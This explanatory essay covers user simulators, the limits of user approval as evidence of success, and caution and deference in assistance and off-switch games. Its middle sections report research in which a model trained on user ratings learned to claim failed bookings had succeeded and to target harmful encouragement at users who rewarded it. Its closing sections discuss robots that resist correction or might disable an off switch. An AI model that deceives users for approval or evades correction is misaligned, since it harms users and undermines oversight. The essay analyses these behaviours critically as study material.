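The agent did worse with UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues blame the models' trouble with complicated instructions. The same problem may have affected an experiment by Naous and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's score as an assistant on maths and coding tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user. They consider the lower score more realistic, but they had no human users on those tasks for comparison.

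*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated user with people in four countries on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. For American participants, the simulator underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. The gap averaged 15.1 percentage points, but it was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using the simulator's results over five runs.

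Simulators also disobey their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven simulators on 375 tasks, using a language model as the grader. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken a rule. The most common violation overall was volunteering information before the agent asked. One simulator opened the conversation by giving a name and phone number. Agents usually still passed the task, but with about one fewer tool call, so the final score did not show that the user had done some of their work.

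### Answering and correcting

Simulated users often answer questions more accurately than real people do. In *KnowledgeGain*, a 2026 study of science news, people answered 35.2% of questions correctly, got 40.7% wrong and answered "don't know" to the rest. A language model answering in their place got 91.6% right and never answered "don't know". Giving it personas barely helped. With limited memory, a "don't know" option and answers sampled from probabilities it stated, the model got 38.2% right and answered "don't know" to 30.8%. Replies to a clarifying question may be easier to predict. A human check of the simulator in REVOIR, an agent that asks such questions, found agreement in 72 of 89 cases.

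Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied corrections in 1,777 WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A simulator based on the model GPT-6 Luna read each conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. Another language model labelled which messages pushed back, and whether the assistant had been right:

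| The assistant | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's claim, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's claim, incorrectly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mostly responded to whether the assistant agreed with them, whereas Luna responded to whether the assistant was right and often disputed the claim it was supposed to believe. A designer who relied on Luna would expect users to object almost five times as often as they do when the assistant endorses a mistaken claim. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement much as people do, but pushed back about twice as often overall.

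### Losing patience and leaving

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 shopping conversations between people and either a helpful recommender or a deliberately confusing one. People reported more than twice as much frustration with the confusing one. The paper then tested three user simulators. One had only a prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it got too annoyed. The other two learned from human conversations, one through examples in its prompt and the other through training, and they adapted to the confusing recommender more realistically. All three still differed noticeably from people.

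Prompted simulators are especially bad at ending conversations. Naous and colleagues scored predicted endings with F1, which penalises missed and false endings and has a maximum of 100. UserLM-8b scored 63.5, while prompted models scored between 1.4 and 15.3.

The participants in τ-bench studies were role-playing, so they had no reason of their own to leave. Chen used 2,790 real sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of the chats, a simulator received the real conversation so far and the customer's demographic details, then wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Among eventual buyers, the two rates were almost the same.

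Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient. Its average bias fell to about a fifth of its earlier size, but it became too reluctant when playing buyers, and the difference in bias between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Chen concludes that simulators cannot make the right customers reluctant. But even a perfect forecaster would show some difference if it did not know who would buy. Suppose half the customers will buy, and 10% of them resist in their next message, compared with 40% of the others. The best forecast for a customer who might be in either group is 25%, which is too high for buyers and too low for everyone else. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from value uncertainty rather than a bad model of how unwilling people behave. Value uncertainty cannot explain the original simulator's bias, because that simulator was too keen on average.

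A newer trained model, UserLM-2.0, is better at staying on task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) counts a conversation as valid if the simulated user conveys at least 80% of its requirements, ends the conversation, avoids basic errors and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors of artificial text. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. However, its training penalised it for leaving before it had stated every requirement, even when the assistant was unhelpful, so it is probably a poor model of people who give up.

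### Right on average, wrong about this user

Suppose half of users always answer "price" and half always answer "time". A simulator that tosses a coin for each user will match the overall split but get half of the individuals wrong.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a similar failure when four language models answered survey questions in place of real people, given only their demographics. On an American survey, the models came close to the overall spread of answers when asked for the probability of each one. But at predicting individual answers, the best model only tied with a simple table of the most common answer among similar people, which was right 58.9% of the time. On a survey of 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

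The models also relied too heavily on stereotypes. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. A simulator told that a traveller is a student might similarly overestimate the chance that they want the cheapest flight. A few of the traveller's past messages might improve its predictions more than any demographic profile, but this study did not test that.

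### One reply where people give many

Simulators can also produce the same polite, cooperative reply for nearly every user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators by giving them the goals of real WildChat users, using 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described how each user behaved, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups.

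The researchers then compared how real and simulated users were distributed across these groups, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On coding, two sets of real users with similar goals scored 0.028, while the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. It missed terse, businesslike users and invented users who filled their messages with greetings and thanks. Since the simulators had the real users' goals, most of this gap must come from how the simulators respond.

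Randomly choosing between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the score only to 0.226. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) repeated the coding test with stock personas, and the simulators still behaved alike. Giving them traits found in real conversations made their behavior much closer to that of people. But a simulator can have a realistic share of terse users and still make the wrong ones terse, as with Chen's bored customers.

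### Are the probabilities calibrated?

When a calibrated simulator assigns a 20% probability to pushback, users push back about 20% of the time. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. both report a "calibration error", but they use the term for the gap between an agent's success with people and its success with simulators, which doesn't test the probabilities a simulator assigns to users' replies.

Surveys provide more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues scored the models' stated probabilities with log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to a person's actual answer, so lower scores are better. On the American survey, the models scored between 0.84 and 1.03, worse than the demographic table's score of about 0.81. *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction-trained models match human answers better when they state percentages than when researchers read the probabilities of the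 answer tokens directly.

A full test in conversation would group predicted replies by their forecast probability and check how often the predictions in each group came true. The dialogue studies above mostly compare overall rates, and even the predicted overall rates can be far off. Luna objected to 27.1% of all endorsements, while real users objected to 8.2%.

### Fixing the goal and resampling

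Suppose an assistant uses a simulator to predict a hundred times how a user would answer "price or time?", without specifying the user's goal, and both goals are equally likely. If the simulator samples a new goal each time, about fifty answers will be "price", whether users always answer correctly or answer at random. The spread of answers therefore mixes uncertainty about the goal with noise in the user's responses. If the simulator instead uses the same goal every time, the spread won't include the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants.

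To separate the two, the assistant can:

1. draw several possible goals from its belief;
2. put one goal in the simulator's prompt and sample many replies to the same question;
3. sort the replies by meaning and calculate their entropy;
4. do the same for the other goals and average the entropies, which gives the residual reaction uncertainty;
5. pool all the replies, calculate their entropy and subtract the residual.

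The last step gives the part of the reaction uncertainty that concerns values. In the flight example at e = 0.1, about 90 of 100 replies would be "price" under the cheapest-flight goal, and about 10 of 100 under the fastest-flight goal. The procedure then recovers the earlier split of 0.469 bits of residual uncertainty and 0.531 bits that concern values.

PROUR, the agent that chooses between asking the user and checking a database, applies the procedure above to its own next action instead of the user's reply. Li and colleagues have a language model propose several readings of the user's goal independently, then estimate the probability of each action under each reading.

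Replies must be sorted by meaning before entropy is calculated. If two goals each produce ten replies and no two are worded identically, counting each wording separately gives a pooled entropy of 4.32 bits and a residual of 3.32 bits. The difference is one bit, the largest possible for two goals, even if the goal has no effect on what users mean. Taking only one reply per goal causes a similar error, because the residual is then always zero and any noise is counted as value uncertainty.

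A simulated user also has to stick to its goal. In a test by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o playing a user kept to its original intent 71% of the time when an assistant suggested doing something else, and UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time. If simulated users abandon their goals, those with different goals reply more alike, and the assistant underestimates how much a user's answer would reveal about what they want.

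If the simulator varies too little and makes fewer mistakes than real users do, the assistant will expect too much from each answer, as it does when it sets e too low. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, adds variation but not necessarily the right amount. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that a Llama model's choices in business experiments clustered on a few values, while people's choices were spread out, and that the model's spread changed with the temperature. A designer could instead set the error rate using recorded replies from users whose goals are known.

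Even with a realistic simulator, the variation that remains after fixing the user's goal reflects both uncertainty about the user's style and response noise. The assistant can separate the two by also fixing a style, such as "careful" or "careless", and resampling. Any variation left is response noise, provided the simulated responses vary as those of real users with that style do.

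## Does a good reaction show that the user got what they wanted?

Even a perfect forecast of the user's next message would not show whether the assistant had helped. For example, a user who always says "thanks" is easy to predict, but says it even when the answer didn't help. A system trained to earn thanks, approval or continued use can get better at pleasing people without getting better at giving them what they want.

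### How much a "thanks" reveals

Suppose the assistant gives each flight a probability of 0.5, books the cheapest without asking, and the user says "thanks". Because the two starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out of Bayes' rule:

**p(right flight given thanks) = p(thanks given right) ÷ (p(thanks given right) + p(thanks given wrong))**

If users say "thanks" 95% of the time in either case, the result is 0.95 ÷ 1.9, or 0.5, so the belief doesn't move. Other users' reactions are more informative:

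| Says "thanks" after the right flight | Says "thanks" after the wrong flight | Belief that it was right, after "thanks" | Belief that it was right, after no "thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 |

In the second row, a missing "thanks" changes the belief much more than a "thanks" does, because an omission is rare after the right flight and three times as common after the wrong one. If an assistant always booked the cheapest flight for this user, it would need about 20 thank-yous to become as confident as it would be after one answer to "price or time?" at e = 0.1. Even that number assumes each "thanks" is independent evidence, which it isn't if the user is polite out of habit.

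A system trained on thanks counts each "thanks" as a success, whether or not the user got what they wanted. Suppose 95% of users say "thanks" when the assistant guesses which of two flights they want and books it, even if the guess is wrong, but only 85% do when it shows them both flights, because they have to choose. The system will learn to guess, even though guessing is worth 5 points on average and showing both flights is worth 6.

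Continued use is also weak evidence that users got what they wanted. People may keep using an assistant because their employer pays for it, or because they haven't yet noticed its mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it did too much to agree with and please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

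OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. This early assessment did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

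Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because users had reacted well. Those reactions were a poor check on the new training signal, since both measured whether people liked the responses.

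OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This fits the second row of the table, but what went wrong may not be the assistant's fault. If the cheap fare has sold out, a user may give a thumbs-down to an assistant that tells them so plainly. Training a system on such ratings can reward it for hiding bad news.

### Learning to hide a failed booking

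Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model would learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had almost always behaved well in their test conversations, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talked to simulated users, who drew on 128,000 opening prompts about therapy, bookings, risky decisions and politics.
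2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

In the booking conversations, the user wanted a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

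In the therapy conversations, the researchers varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the only clue was the user's favourite colour. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded it and 20% of those with other users.

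The model had learned how its users would react, but not what would be good for them. One simulated user had high blood pressure and had been trying to quit smoking for years. The user's wish to quit affected the reward only if it affected the rating.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference to the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Existing sycophancy tests often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users rewarded harm.

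Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They also used language models to simulate users, and these imitate real people imperfectly. Their results show that training on approval can produce targeted deception, but not how often this would happen in practice.

### What happens with real people

Experiments with people have since found that approval can rise while outcomes get worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In a set of Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed 51% of the actions described.

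The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or one that disapproved of their behaviour. Afterwards, those who had the sycophantic assistant were about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

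If these people wanted to repair the relationship, their approval resembles the last row of the table, where a "thanks" is weak evidence that something went wrong. But the study did not determine what each person wanted, and some may have been better off without an apology. It also had no neutral assistant, so it could not show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval.

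*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment with similar results, in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. These participants, too, rated the agreeable responses as better.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one given no special instructions, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. They tested accuracy by having a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others used one to improve their emails.

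| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective assistant (5-point scale) | Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

In Naveed and Fain's study, people were least satisfied with the objective assistant, which was the most accurate. Their ratings of the other three did not differ significantly, although accuracy ranged from 8.7% to 59.6%. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups. With around 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed small differences. It also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so the results don't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. People may have disliked the objective assistant's tone.

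Flattery does not always win approval or distort decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of economic decisions, such as how much to invest or give away. Each person said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone. About 62% of the points the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, but talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart.

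A more sycophantic version of the chatbot reduced this effect, but people also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Together with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that people prefer an agreeable assistant to a critical one, but that making current models even more agreeable gains little or no extra approval. That would limit how far training on approval pushes a model towards flattery in general, but it wouldn't push the model to be more accurate.

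These findings also depend on how researchers define sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on the benchmark that mainly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on the one that measures broader forms of validation.

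### Regret that comes later, or never

Measuring users' reactions later might help. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for and against this plan. They used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case, which could distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

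In some conversations, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it. One said "it wasn't me". A rating collected after they sent the message would have captured that regret. But most of the users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so a later rating would probably have been as positive as an earlier one. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they could not tell how common either outcome was.

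### When a reaction is good evidence

Reactions can still be useful evidence if the assistant has the right response model. In the third row of the table, users rarely say "thanks" for the wrong flight, so a single "thanks" raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.83. For the users in the first row, the same calculation correctly leaves the belief unchanged.

As with other response models, the designer needs some cases where they know whether users got what they wanted, such as travellers who stated their preference in advance or later paid to change their booking. Chat logs usually record the "thanks" but not whether the flight was right. A "thanks" from someone who complains freely is also stronger evidence that it was right than one from someone who thanks everybody.

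The model must also account for what the assistant said and what the user could see. If the assistant invents a confirmation number, the user will react as they would to a real booking, so their "thanks" is no evidence that the booking exists. If the assistant flatters the user, some of the user's approval is probably for the flattery.

People seem to make a similar correction when they take advice from AI. Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a model in which users expect a chatbot to favour their side, so they discount what it tells them. The correction fails when the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expect. An assistant could discount users' approval in the same way, but this would also fail if its replies were more flattering than the ones its response model was based on.

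Training an assistant to earn good reactions can make those reactions weaker evidence that users got what they wanted. Suppose half of bookings fail, and the assistant honestly reports each failure. Users say "thanks" 95% of the time after a success and 20% of the time after a failure, so a "thanks" means an 83% chance that the booking worked. The developer then trains the assistant to earn more thanks, and it learns to report every booking as a success. Users now say "thanks" 95% of the time in both cases, so a "thanks" means only a 50% chance that the booking worked. Anyone still using the old response model would estimate 83% and conclude from the extra thanks that more bookings were succeeding. The developer would have to check real bookings again after each round of training.

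### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Even a correct response model doesn't determine what counts as success if the assistant changes the user's values. Suppose a user wants the cheapest flight. The assistant describes everything they could do in London with three extra hours, and they decide they want the fastest flight instead. They book it and sincerely thank the assistant. The booking is worth 10 points by their new values and 0 by their old ones.

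Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which θ can change at every step:

**p(state′, θ′ given state, θ, assistant's action)**

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The user goal model at the ticket desk also let the machine's move affect the user's goal. Carroll and colleagues ask which version of the person should judge the result when the versions disagree.

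In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates this the first time, and his reaction scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and his reaction scores +100 every time after that. If the assistant adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him.

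Judging everything by a person's original values would protect Bob, but it fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was. And if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, an assistant following the same rule would keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind.

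Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules:

| Which values count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Their values at the end | Rewards converting Bob even sooner |
| Their values at the start | Locks people into old values, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| The values they would have had without the assistant | Ignores any improvement the assistant could bring, and can still push Derek into poetry |
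| Their values at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how those values develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Their current values, looking only one step ahead | Misses delayed harm, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait |
| One version of their values, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| All versions, each of which must do at least as well as if the assistant did nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

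The rules conflict because no policy is best for both the original Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories, and the converted Bob, who always does. Learning more about him would not resolve the conflict, because the example already assumes that the assistant knows both sets of values and exactly how its actions change them.

We can't tell from the rewards alone which Bob is right either. Suppose a tutor introduces a reluctant pupil to mathematics, and the pupil comes to love it. The rewards could be the same as Bob's, but most people would approve of the tutor's influence.

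This analysis also complicates OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction. Looking further ahead would discourage clickbait, because the loss of trust would eventually worsen users' reactions. But it would also give an assistant more time to benefit from converting Bob, whose later satisfaction would be genuine.

The last rule in the table allows an assistant to influence people if every version of them would accept the result. A therapy chatbot might pass this test if its users would welcome the change both before and after it happens. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without settling whose values should count.

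## How does confusing the two distort caution?

An assistant that is wrong about what a user wants will repeat the mistake until something corrects it, while surprises in how the user reacts tend to cancel out. The assistant therefore usually needs to be more cautious when it is unsure what the user wants than when it is unsure how the user will react. A designer who confuses the two may build an assistant that avoids anything people disagree about, or one that acts confidently on a guess about what the user wants.

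### Mistakes that repeat and surprises that average out

Suppose an assistant helps the same user n times, and each outcome is worth some number of points. The assistant's error about the user's values has variance V and affects every outcome equally. The user's reactions add variance R to each outcome, independently each time. Averaging the outcomes leaves the shared error as it was and divides the variance of the independent part by n:

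**variance of the average outcome = V + R ÷ n**

With V = 1 and R = 9, the reactions dominate at first and then almost disappear:

| Interactions | From values | From reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

A designer who knew only that one interaction has a variance of 10 could not work out the last row. Attributing all of that variance to uncertainty about reactions would give 0.1 for a hundred interactions, about ten times too low, while attributing it all to uncertainty about values would give 10, about ten times too high.

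Anything that repeats belongs in V, even if it isn't about values. For example, a user who always hears "price or time?" the wrong way round will keep misleading the assistant. Errors in a reward model can also affect every user of a chatbot at once. If the errors differ independently from user to user, they cancel out in the developer's overall average, but each user is still affected by their own.

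Averages are a poor guide when one bad outcome can't be undone. If each conversation independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm in 1,000 conversations is about 63%. An assistant also needs to be cautious when the user's reaction is itself what matters. When talking to someone in crisis, it may know that the person wants to be safe, but not whether a blunt question will make them open up or leave. Good conversations with other people would not make up for mishandling this one.

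### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Caution can also mean letting a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the team that introduced assistance games, analyses this choice as a game between a person and a robot with an off switch. The robot can take a particular action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. As in other assistance games, only the person knows how much the action is worth.

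Suppose the action is to rebook a user's flight. This is worth +6 points with probability 0.6 and −6 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once earns 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6, or 1.2 points on average. If the assistant waits and the user decides wrongly with probability e, it earns:

**0.6 × 6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 6 × e = 3.6 − 6e**

| Chance that the user decides wrongly (e) | Acting | Deferring |
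|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Deferring is better only when e is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the assistant would be wrong to rebook. More generally, if rebooking is good with probability p of at least 0.5, deferring scores 6 × (1 − p − e) points higher than acting, so the assistant should defer when the user is less likely than the assistant to make a mistake.

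Value uncertainty therefore favours deferring, and response noise counts against it. A single measure of how unpredictable the user is would combine them:

| | Chance that rebooking is good | Chance that the user decides wrongly | Chance that the user allows it | Reaction uncertainty | Acting | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknown wishes, reliable user** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.971 bits | 1.2 | 3.6 |
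| **Known wishes, unreliable user** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.971 bits | 6 | 3.6 |

The user's decision is equally hard to predict in both rows, but deferring gains 2.4 points in one and loses 2.4 in the other. If an assistant deferred whenever it was unsure what the user would do, it would get one of these cases wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. Waiting for a perfectly rational person never does worse than acting, however confident the robot is, because the person stops the action only when it is bad. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. They then allow for mistakes, assuming that the robot's belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

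**advantage of deferring = σ² × (average slope of the person's policy) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)**

The person's policy gives the probability that they will allow the action, depending on how much it is worth. The policy's slope shows how strongly the decision depends on that worth. If the person decided at random, the slope would be zero and only the loss from being overruled would remain. In the model, unlike in the rebooking example, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

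They illustrate the unreliable case with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that deferring is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty when the person makes mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) rebuilds the game with one probability for what the person prefers and another for whether the person acts rationally, which separates the two uncertainties as the rebooking example does.

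In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. When it was more uncertain than that, it deferred more readily but achieved less, and the loss was sharper when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't fix an overconfident robot just by making it as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extends the game to other beliefs and kinds of irrationality, describes the same tradeoff between deference and usefulness.

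### Objections to the off-switch argument

The robot needs accurate estimates of both uncertainties. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Ryan Carey's 2018 argument that a robot with the wrong starting beliefs about the person's values or rationality may still resist correction. If the assistant in the rebooking example thought e was 0.45 when it was really 0.1, it would act and earn 1.2 points instead of 3.0. It would make the same mistake if it knew e but wrongly believed that rebooking was 95% likely to be good.

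*The Veto Variable* also describes Paul Christiano's counterargument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown might produce an assistant that stays open to correction. This deference need not depend on an estimate of e, so a wrong estimate would do less damage. But for the same reason, the assistant might defer to someone who is unreliable.

The game also assumes that waiting has no downside. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this assumption. At e = 0.1, for example, deferring gains 1.8 points, so interrupting the user isn't worth it if the annoyance outweighs that gain.

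Garber and colleagues' own objection is that even a perfectly rational person may lack information. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
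| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This earns 1 point on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75.

Here the user has no response noise, and both sides know that the user wants the files deleted. But when asked about legacy code, the user refuses proposals that would work and agrees to ones that would fail, while the user's answers about modern code are always right. A designer who summarised this user with one error rate would miss that the errors depend on what the assistant proposes.

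If the assistant told the user which code it has, the user could make every decision, which would solve this problem. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. The effects of limited communication are less predictable, and the best plan can even involve less deference as a result. Their proofs cover a single decision with free feedback and a rational person.

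Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge a loophole. In their game, the robot can learn what the action is worth only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Penalising uncertainty during training

Developers can also build caution into a chatbot's training. A chatbot trained against a reward model can learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. The scores then keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. If several reward models give a response different scores, one of them may be scoring it too highly, so the developer can lower the response's score.

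Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. One takes the average. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts the variance multiplied by a number λ, which the developer chooses. With five reward models and λ = 0.5, the rules could give:

| | Scores | Average | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
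|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain response | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd response | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |

Averaging favours the odd response, while the two cautious rules favour the plain one.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true standard because they could not afford to have people judge every response. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then used the ensembles' scores either to pick the best of up to 12,500 chatbot responses to each prompt or to train the chatbot with PPO.

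When the chatbot picked the best of many responses, the ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the cautious rules did not. With PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization if the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the chatbot noticeably worse.

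This is good evidence for caution about a reward model's mistakes. It does not show what to do when people want different things, because every reversed label was a mistake about one true standard. The cautious rules also do not protect against errors that all the reward models share, such as the overrating of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula. Writing c for a number that sets how cautious the rule is:

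**cautious score = −c × ln(average of exp(−score ÷ c))**

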